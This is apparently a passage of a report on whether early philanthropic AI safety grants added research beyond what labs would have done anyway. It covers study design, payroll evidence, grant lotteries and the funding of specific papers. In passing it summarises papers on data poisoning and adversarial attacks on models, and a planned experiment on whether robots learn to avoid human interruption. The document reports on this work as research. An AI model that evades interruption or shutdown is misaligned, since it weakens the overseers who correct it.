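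The number of labs is a further limit. With n labs in each group, the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is roughly:

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

"Reliably" here means an 80% chance of finding a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test. With 20 funded labs and 20 comparison labs, the formula gives a smallest reliably detectable effect of 2.8 × √0.1, or about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. If the number of safety students per lab has a standard deviation of two, a grant must add about 1.8 safety students to reach that threshold. For a grant that funds three students, about 60% of them would have to be additional. The study would usually miss the effect of a grant that added one student, and would need about 64 labs in each group to detect it reliably.

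Evaluators can detect smaller effects by adjusting for the number of safety students each lab had before the grant. If that number has a correlation of 0.8 with the number afterward, the adjustment reduces the unexplained spread by 40%, and a study of forty labs could then detect an effect of about 1.1 students. Open Philanthropy's four large early awards funded far fewer labs than that, so a finding of "no significant effect" for those grants would be very weak evidence that they had no effect.

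### Spending and payroll records

Payroll records reveal fungibility much better than papers do, because they show which account paid each person each month. If a professor moves a safety student from a company gift to the new grant, the records will show which student the gift pays next, and thesis titles will show whether that student works on safety.

If the grant added safety research, the records should show new safety students, or existing students who switched to safety when the grant began, while the lab spends as much on safety from its other accounts as before. If the lab used the grant to replace other safety funding, the records should show the same students doing safety research, but paid from a different account.

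Economists already have this kind of data for other purposes. For *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues linked universities' grant transactions to tax, earnings and census records so they could follow people after they left a lab. The university records covered 33 institutions that received about a third of federal research money, according to Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding*. Funding delays had no effect on people's careers in labs with several grants, which suggests that the delays caused the losses in labs with one grant. Another cause would probably have affected both kinds of lab.

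For a single lab, it would be enough for the funder to ask for a spreadsheet listing each member's research topic and source of pay for the year before the grant and each year after it. A professor with ten students could compile it in perhaps an hour. A funder that gives money as a gift has less right to ask for this information than a sponsor with a contract, and some universities might object on privacy grounds, but a funder can make the spreadsheet a condition of the grant before it pays.

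Even a complete list doesn't show what the professor would have done without the grant. The company gift in the example might have been about to run out, and the grant might have kept a safety student in the lab who would otherwise have left. The accounts would look the same if the professor had moved the student onto the grant to free up the gift.

### Applicants near a funding line

Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers, as Jacob and Lefgren did for the NIH, addresses selection more directly, because chance often decides who wins near the cutoff. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a study of 620 successful Australian grants, 59% of which would sometimes have gone unfunded with different reviewers. In an earlier study that Wang describes, even the top-ranked proposal would have missed the cutoff between 9% and 35% of the time, depending on which two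 reviewers scored it.

Further from the cutoff, review scores do help predict later success. Among 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, Wang found that those with the highest average scores later earned more citations than a random selection would have. An evaluator should therefore compare only the labs closest to the cutoff, but that leaves fewer labs, so the study can detect only larger effects.

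Results from other fields suggest that extra grants do less for established researchers. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020) describes a study in which NSF economics grants helped younger researchers publish in highly ranked journals but had no significant effect on researchers 5 to 15 years past the doctorate once the study accounted for reviewers' evaluations. It also cites research from Slovenia in which public grants led to excellent publications only when most of a researcher's funding came from one source. That fits the idea that a grant matters less to a professor who has several, though neither result concerns what the researchers chose to study.

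Comparing funded professors with rejected ones requires tracking all the rejected ones, including those who never reapply. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* reports on more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programs in four countries. Among applicants who applied again, narrow losers seemed to have achieved a higher citation impact than narrow winners, as if rejection had improved their work. RoRI thinks the likelier explanation is that losers tended to reapply only if their research had gone well. A safety funder that tracked only the rejected professors who reapplied for safety money would similarly miss those who had dropped the subject, and would overestimate how much safety research labs do without a grant.

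Rejected applicants may also find money elsewhere. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Rosenbloom, Ginther and colleagues, 2015) points out that this makes near-miss studies understate the effect of research money. Benefits to colleagues, such as overhead payments that support the whole university, do the same. The paper instead compared chemistry funding and publications across 147 universities over 20 years, and found that funding had a strong positive effect on publications.

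Rejected professors' other funding is a source of error in the comparison, but it also gives a safety funder useful evidence. If they do the same safety research with an NSF award, the winners could probably have done so too, and the grants probably added little safety research in the winners' labs. Comparing whole universities would also capture effects on other labs, but one grant of $334,400 a year is much too small to detect in a university's totals.

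A near-miss comparison also applies only to people near the funding cutoff, and the most famous professors seldom are. The early safety grants had no cutoff. Open Philanthropy approached Liang and helped him prepare a proposal, so it had no ranked list with a runner-up just below him.

### Lotteries among qualified applicants

If a funder picks winners at random from a list of qualified applicants, winners and losers will be alike in everything on average, including how much they already wanted to work on safety. The European Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and several other funders have used such lotteries, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). They usually set a minimum standard and draw from every proposal that meets it.

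The Health Research Council of New Zealand began awarding some grants by lottery in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compares winners and losers as in a medical trial, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 33% fewer to 39% more. Winners received 6% more citations, with an interval from 21% fewer to 43% more.

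These intervals include no effect, Jacob and Lefgren's estimate of 7%, and effects several times as large. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept, according to HERC, a health economics center at Oxford. The team plans to continue the research using the British Academy's small grants, which also use a lottery.

The Austrian 1000 Ideas program has chosen its winners partly by lottery since 2019. Vingre reports that projects it funded had more varied citation results than projects with the Austrian fund's ordinary grants. But that comparison combines the effect of the money with the effect of the program's deliberate choice of riskier ideas. An evaluator would need to compare winners and losers of the same lottery to find out what the grants themselves added.

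A lottery removes selection bias but doesn't prevent relabeling. If winners start calling their robustness research "safety" because of the grant, while losers still call theirs "robustness", a count of safety papers will show an effect even if both groups do identical work. The evaluator would still need payroll records and someone to read the papers without knowing which labs had won. Losers can also find other funding, just as applicants who narrowly miss a grant can.

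Funders may dislike rejecting an excellent proposal by chance. *A Principled Approach* raises the same objection to drawing lots among all proposals above a minimum standard, since a clearly weaker proposal can beat a stronger one. A funder can mostly avoid this problem by funding the best proposals outright and drawing lots only among those that reviewers can't rank.

### The UK Alignment Project as a test

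Large calls for safety research proposals now make some of these comparisons possible. The UK's Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals in its first round and funded 60, according to UK AISI. The other 41 applicants reached the full-proposal stage but did not receive funding. Comparing all 60 funded applicants with all 41 unfunded ones could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.57 standard deviations, much smaller than a comparison of 20 labs with 20 others could detect.

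But the 41 aren't all near misses. If only 15 on each side of the line were close enough to compare, the smallest detectable effect would rise to about one standard deviation. The projects come from mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as machine learning, and at least one winner is a nonprofit. A comparison confined to machine learning professors would therefore have even fewer cases.

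Additional research is easier to identify in some projects than in others. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists at Yale and MIT, received a grant to apply the economics of incentives and information to AI alignment. If similar economists who narrowly missed out on a grant did no alignment work over the next three years, that would be fairly strong evidence that such grants add research. In other projects, the new part is harder to see. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will study a training method that Silverstein had already helped develop. They plan to test it at a larger scale and find out whether it makes models easier to steer toward safer outcomes. An evaluator would have to look for those tests, because a count of papers on the method would include work that was already under way.

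The shortlisted losers also differ from professors who never applied, because UK AISI's staff helped them improve their plans before the final decision. If Mancuso and Broström are right that applying can change what people study, the losers may do more safety research because of the program. Comparing them with the winners would then measure what the money added after that help, but would miss the effect of the call itself. Some losers may also win funding for their improved proposals from another safety funder.

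UK AISI could learn much more from a later round by planning the test in advance. Suppose reviewers again had 101 full proposals and money for 60. They could fund the 40 best, reject the 21 weakest and draw 20 winners at random from the 40 in between. With 20 labs in each group, one round could detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. Combining four such rounds would halve that minimum. The institute would also need to collect the same records from losers as from winners, perhaps by paying every shortlisted applicant a small fee to report on the lab's students and topics for a few years.

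### What cuts in other funding would reveal

Recent cuts in American science funding could provide a different kind of test, because they reduce the rest of a lab's budget while the safety grant stays the same. *Science under Threat?* reports that the government had canceled or suspended 1,996 NSF grants by January 2026.

Suppose one group of labs has safety grants and another doesn't, but every lab starts with three safety students and loses an NSF award of about the same size. If, after two years, the labs with safety grants still average three safety students and the others average one, the grants would appear to be supporting two students per lab who would otherwise have left. If both groups average two, the grants would seem to make little difference, because professors without them had found other ways to protect the work.

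The test could also reveal relabeling. A professor with a safety grant who loses an award for robotics has a strong reason to present the robotics students' projects as safety research. Payroll records would show whether those students moved onto the safety grant, and their papers would show whether their experiments changed. If the professor kept the grant for the original safety students and let the robotics students go, the earmark probably restricted what the lab could do.

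Any such result would describe a lab under pressure, and the same grant might not have saved any student positions in 2019. The cuts also weren't random. The government screened grants for words it disliked, many of them about gender and race, so labs that study bias in AI may have lost more awards than others, and some of their professors may have changed topics out of fear. Awards that ended because the government cut funding to a whole university, regardless of subject, would make a fairer comparison.

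The end of a safety grant is another natural test, though an ambiguous one. If the safety students finish and nobody replaces them, the grant was probably paying for research the lab wouldn't otherwise have done. If the lab continues safety research with other money, it might have done that research without the grant, or four years of working on the subject might have persuaded the professor to continue. A list of who was working on what before the grant began would help distinguish these explanations, but the funder has to collect it at the start.

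## What the record of the early grants shows

Open Philanthropy's announcements of its early grants don't list who was working on what in each lab when the money arrived. Proposals, papers and the papers' acknowledgments provide some of this information. They are most informative for Liang, whose group published several relevant papers shortly before the grant began.

### Liang's lab before the grant

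Liang already had a safety grant. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) describes a project on robustness and failure detection for which the Future of Life Institute recommended $255,160. The institute planned to fund such projects for up to three years, with most starting by September 2015, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Over three years, Liang's award would come to about $85,000 a year, a quarter of what Open Philanthropy later gave each year. The two grants could have overlapped for more than a year.

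In that earlier proposal, Liang planned to train models that stay reliable when conditions change, to learn the underlying reasons for correct predictions, and to detect when a model's assumptions have failed. The four topics he later gave Open Philanthropy were robustness against adversarial attacks, verification, "knowing what you don't know", and supervision in natural language.

"Knowing what you don't know" continued the earlier project most directly. By 2016 Liang's group had built a system that, under certain assumptions, is guaranteed either to answer a question correctly or to decline to answer. Kumar lists Steinhardt and Liang's paper on estimating a model's errors too, but it also appears under the grant to the summer program, so adding up the papers from each award would count it twice.

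The group was also studying attacks before July 2017. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, which it posted in June 2017, measures how much damage an attacker can do by adding corrupted examples to a model's training data. In one test, adding 3% bad data raised a review classifier's error rate from 12% to 23%.

In July, Jia and Liang posted *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They tested programs that answer questions about a paragraph by adding a misleading sentence to each paragraph, and one program's score fell from 75.8 to 34.8 out of 100. Jia and Liang presented this mainly as a test of whether programs understand language. They thanked the NSF, Facebook and Microsoft, but no safety funder. So when Open Philanthropy's grant began, the lab was finishing a project that fit the grant's first topic, and other funders had paid for it.

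The other two topics had weaker precedents. Neurotree, an online database of academics, lists two NSF awards to Liang for research on language, one that began in 2015 and one that ran from 2016 to 2021. The second involves a program that improves by asking users to rephrase sentences. Using language to give an AI system its goals would have extended this work, though in a natural direction. The new verification topic was whether people had implemented the system correctly, whereas the earlier proposal had promised guarantees about a model's predictions.

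Professors naturally propose research on familiar subjects, so the overlap doesn't show that the lab would have done the same amount of this research without the grant. Whether it would have depends on how much flexible money it was already spending on safety. One sign that it was spending some is *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, which Koh and Liang posted in March 2017. It traces a model's prediction back to the training examples that influenced it. The Future of Life Institute and a Microsoft faculty fellowship funded the paper. Liang had won the fellowship in 2014, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Percy Liang*, and it was probably flexible money.

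If the lab would have spent $85,000 a year of flexible money on safety without Open Philanthropy's grant, the same amount the Future of Life Institute had been giving, the budget model gives an additionality of 75%. The true figure could be well below that if Microsoft and Facebook were already funding a lot of work that qualified as safety research.

### Who else paid for the papers

During the grant, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang extended the group's work on attacks by developing a way to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the errors that any attack of a given strength can cause. They first applied it to small networks in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), then to deeper ones in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). For one four-layer network that reads handwritten digits, they proved that no attack of a certain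 strength could push the error rate above 18%. An older method could guarantee nothing for the same network. The attack they tried produced an error rate of 9%.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) returned to corrupted training data. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carmon and colleagues, explored cheaper ways to train models that resist attacks, and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) applied robustness guarantees to language. The group also continued its work on the third topic in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019).

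Two other papers fit Liang's proposal to the Future of Life Institute better than they fit the list he gave Open Philanthropy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) concerns models that must do well even on the group of examples where they perform worst. *WILDS* (2020) is a benchmark that tests models on data unlike their training data. Liang had already proposed to optimize for the worst case across a range of conditions in the earlier project. These papers therefore look more like the continuation of an existing program, though continuing it was within the grant's terms because Open Philanthropy had left the agenda open.

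The table gives the funders of nine of the group's papers, which are only part of its output.

| Paper | Posted | Safety funders | Other funders include |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* | March 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Microsoft |
| *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* | June 2017 | Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy | Hertz Foundation, NSF |
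| *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* | July 2017 | None | NSF, Facebook, Microsoft |
| *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* | November 2018 | Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy | Hertz Foundation, NSF |
| *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* | November 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Facebook, Hertz Foundation |
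| *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* | May 2019 | Open Philanthropy (award to Liang and a student's fellowship) | Google, Stanford, NSF, Sloan Foundation, US Navy |
| *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* | September 2019 | Open Philanthropy (a student's fellowship) | NSF, Google |
| *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* | November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Toyota Research Institute, Stanford, Facebook |
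| *WILDS* | December 2020 | Open Philanthropy | NSF, US Army, Google, several fellowships |

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang thanked Open Philanthropy in their June 2017 paper, even though the main grant began in July. They may have meant the $25,000 planning grant, or added the acknowledgment in a later version. Either way, the main grant can't have caused research that was already finished. Work on the first paper on guaranteed ceilings probably also began before the main grant or very soon after it, because a version existed by the time Zico Kolter and Eric Wong posted a rival method in November 2017.

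Every paper in the table that acknowledges Open Philanthropy also acknowledges other funders, and much of the other funding was student fellowships. Steinhardt had fellowships from the Hertz Foundation and the NSF, Koh had one from Facebook, Jia had one from the NSF, and Shiori Sagawa, who worked on the last two papers, had one from Stanford. These students probably didn't need a safety grant to free them from another sponsor's project.

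Open Philanthropy's grant could still have supported three students, because acknowledgments usually name a student's own fellowship but not the students whom a lab's grant supports. Raghunathan is the most likely example. By May 2019 Raghunathan had fellowships from Google and Open Philanthropy, but the November 2018 paper mentions no fellowship, so one of the two safety awards may have been paying Raghunathan's stipend then. If so, the most important question about Liang's grant may be what Raghunathan would have worked on in 2017 and 2018 without it.

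From 2018 the NSF also funded research on the first topic. It gave $9.98 million over five years to a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, whose members included Liang, according to Penn State, which leads the center. Two of the center's three lines of research are defending models against adversarial inputs and against corrupted training data. Split equally among the seven researchers Penn State names, the money would have given Liang about $285,000 a year, not much less than Open Philanthropy's grant, though the real shares were probably unequal.

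The NSF's money makes it more likely that some papers would have appeared without Open Philanthropy's. But Open Philanthropy's money may still have increased the total amount of robustness research the lab did, because Liang couldn't have moved the NSF's award to other subjects.

### The same results from other groups

If Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had spent that autumn on something else, the field would still have had a practical way to train small networks with a guaranteed ceiling on errors, because Kolter and Wong's method provides one too. On two small networks of the same design, each trained for one of the methods, Kolter and Wong's method guaranteed an error rate of at most 26% and the Stanford method at most 35%. The methods weren't interchangeable, since each did very badly on the network trained for the other.

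The overlap was even closer in 2019. Training a model to resist attacks takes many more images than ordinary training, and people normally have to label those images by hand. Carmon and colleagues showed that unlabeled images help. In the same month, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reported that unlabeled images gave over 95% of the improvement expected from the same number of labeled ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached much the same conclusion in June.

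The Stanford project could still have been fully additional in Liang's lab, since the students might otherwise have worked on translation. But a funder who wants the field to learn something it wouldn't have known gains very little from having the main finding a few weeks earlier. Three separate papers do make the finding more credible. They also show how popular the subject had become by 2019, which makes it more likely that a lab with Liang's expertise would have moved further into it whoever funded the work.

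### Liang's lab after the grant

Open Philanthropy later recommended another $1.5 million over three years for Liang's research, or $500,000 a year, about 50% more per year than before. The renewal suggests Open Philanthropy was satisfied with the first grant, but the announcement contains no evaluation of it.

Because the safety money continued, nobody can see whether the lab would have kept up its safety research with other funds.

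According to Stanford University, Liang now concentrates on making large language models and similar systems more accessible and on testing them rigorously, while robustness is among his past subjects. Stanford also lists his group's publications from 2024 and 2025, which include a benchmark for the cybersecurity risks of language models, a safety benchmark based on regulations, and a proposal for outsiders to report flaws in AI systems, as well as papers on robot control and video generation. So Liang kept working on safety, but the work took a different form, and the 2017 grant may have had little to do with it.

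### Robots with badly specified objectives

Levine and Dragan's proposal, in *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, is unusually specific about its planned experiments. They planned to give real robots objectives likely to cause problems and observe the results. For example, a robot that has to deliver a container of liquid might empty it first, because an empty container is easier to carry. They also planned to interrupt robots mid-task to see whether the robots learned to avoid human interference.

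Dragan had already worked on these problems in theory, writing papers with Russell and others at Berkeley on how a robot can learn what a person wants, whether a robot would let a person switch it off, and how to reduce the side effects of a badly specified objective. Some of that research would surely have continued without this gift, especially since Open Philanthropy was already funding Russell's center. The robot experiments are therefore a better measure of what the gift added to Dragan's work.

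Levine's earlier research was mostly on teaching robots to act from what their cameras see, and the proposal describes Dragan, not Levine, as having done AI safety research before. Safety experiments from Levine's group would therefore be fairly good evidence that the gift changed its research. But Levine had also studied two possible remedies, inferring a person's goals from their behavior and estimating a robot's uncertainty, and some of that research already counted as safety under a broad definition.

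A large part of the project was also ordinary robotics. The safety experiments needed robots that keep learning from experience. Levine and Dragan planned to build on robots that could already push objects and avoid obstacles, and expected to give them much more complex skills in the first year. A paper on better grasping could be preparation for a safety experiment or something Levine's lab would have published anyway.

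In an earlier grasping experiment, a robot came to favor picking up rubber erasers because it found a way to do that early on. Levine and Dragan offered this as an example of how a robot's own experience can bias its later decisions, and proposed to study the problem systematically. They had turned an oddity from existing research into a safety question, but this would count as additional research only if they then ran new experiments to answer it.

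An evaluator judging the gift should look for experiments with deliberately bad objectives or human interruptions. A lab has little reason to run these except to learn about safety, so they would be much stronger evidence than a paper on grasping that thanks the funder. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes the plan but reports no results. It also links to a $775,000 gift to Dragan's lab. That gift suggests that Open Philanthropy thought well of Dragan's work, but it isn't evidence that the first gift had changed the work.

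### Montréal

The Montréal grant offers less to compare because the announcement doesn't list the research directions Bengio proposed. Open Philanthropy planned to publish notes from its conversations with him if they warranted it. The announcement includes no results or evaluation.

The obvious place to look for an effect is safety papers and theses from 2017 to 2021 that thank Open Philanthropy. Even a long list would need careful interpretation, because a paper by Krueger, who was already worried about AI when he arrived, would be much weaker evidence than a thesis by a student who switched from translation to safety in 2018.

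Bengio recalls that he was content to leave safety to others until 2023, which suggests that the grant did not change his own research much. His recollection provides little evidence about its effect on his students.

### Steinhardt's new lab

Steinhardt's 2019 grant raises the separate question of whether it helped his new lab grow faster. He was already committed to safety and didn't need funding to take an interest in it, and the lab had no existing safety budget for the money to replace. Open Philanthropy also knew his views unusually well, because he was one of its technical advisors by early 2017.

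The grant was worth about $370,000 a year for three years. At the cost per student of Liang's grant, it would pay for about ten student-years. Suppose the lab had two, five and seven students in its first three years with the grant, and would have had one, three and five without it. The grant then added five student-years, about half of what it paid for. If the lab would have reached eight students in the fourth year either way, the grant's benefit is that some research happened earlier, plus whatever the extra students went on to do.

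Berkeley probably gave Steinhardt start-up money that he could have used to pay safety students. The grant might have let him save that money for later, which would extend the benefit beyond the first three years.

Open Philanthropy described the grant's purpose loosely enough to include "other areas of machine learning", so Steinhardt's own interests probably did more than the wording to keep the money in safety research. The announcement doesn't describe how the lab grew, so we can't tell from it whether half of the research the grant paid for was additional, or much more or less.

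### What Open Philanthropy thought of the earlier grants

Open Philanthropy published a review of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, to which it had contributed $1,186,000. Liang's earlier grant was one of the 37 in the program. The review appeared about a year and a half after the projects began, or around early 2017.

Open Philanthropy thought nine projects were promising and unlikely to have happened without the program. Four others seemed particularly likely to help the field grow. But eight grants had gone to people or organizations in the effective altruism community, which had worried about AI for years, and these recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. Some of the six projects on policy and strategy might also have gone ahead. Dewey, the program officer, had low confidence in these judgments because he hadn't evaluated the projects in depth. The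 review leaves most projects unnamed, so it doesn't show what he thought of Liang's.

Open Philanthropy also tried to estimate what its own contribution had added. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cutoff when it decided to contribute. Their first-year reports suggested that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But some of the eight might have been funded anyway, because the institute could have shrunk other grants to pay for them. The whole program had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers by then, but Open Philanthropy thought its own effect on such results was probably fairly small, since the program would have gone ahead without it.

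Many of the projects cost little, averaging about $60,000 a year, which is less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. A lab that uses a grant that size to pay a student to work on safety has to find the rest of the money elsewhere. The grant might have drawn other funds into safety research, or it might have paid for part of a project the lab was already doing.

Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about the second possibility, that some proposals only nominally addressed safety and that researchers would in practice "continue other work that the researchers would have carried out anyway". It gave no examples and didn't say how common it thought this was. But it had evidently recognized the relabeling problem by the time it awarded the larger grants to Liang, Bengio, and Levine and Dragan.

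The review also mentions that Russell had argued for including language similar to the institute's in an NSF call for proposals. If private safety grants help persuade the NSF to fund the same subject, they can add research in labs that never received one, an effect that no comparison of labs would detect. The NSF funding would also make it easier for a professor like Liang to do safety research without a private grant, so a later evaluator would conclude that the private money had mattered less.

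The table sets out the evidence for each of the four grants.

| Grant | Signs of additional research | Signs that the work would have happened anyway | What an evaluator still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, 2017 | Much more safety money per year than before; guarantees for deeper networks; Raghunathan may have depended on a safety award in 2018 | Earlier safety grant on similar subjects; related papers before July 2017; students with their own fellowships; NSF center from 2018 | Who paid each student and when; what those students would otherwise have studied |
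| Levine and Dragan, 2017 | Planned safety experiments on real robots; Levine was fairly new to the subject | Dragan's earlier safety papers; robots the lab was already developing | Whether the planned experiments took place, and who did them |
| Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2017 | Freedom for students to explore new safety ideas | Bengio already had some safety projects in mind; some students were already interested | Safety papers and theses that name the grant; what their authors studied before |
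| Steinhardt, 2019 | New lab with room for more students and no existing safety budget to replace | Steinhardt's long commitment to safety; probable start-up money | Number of students each year, compared with similar new professors |
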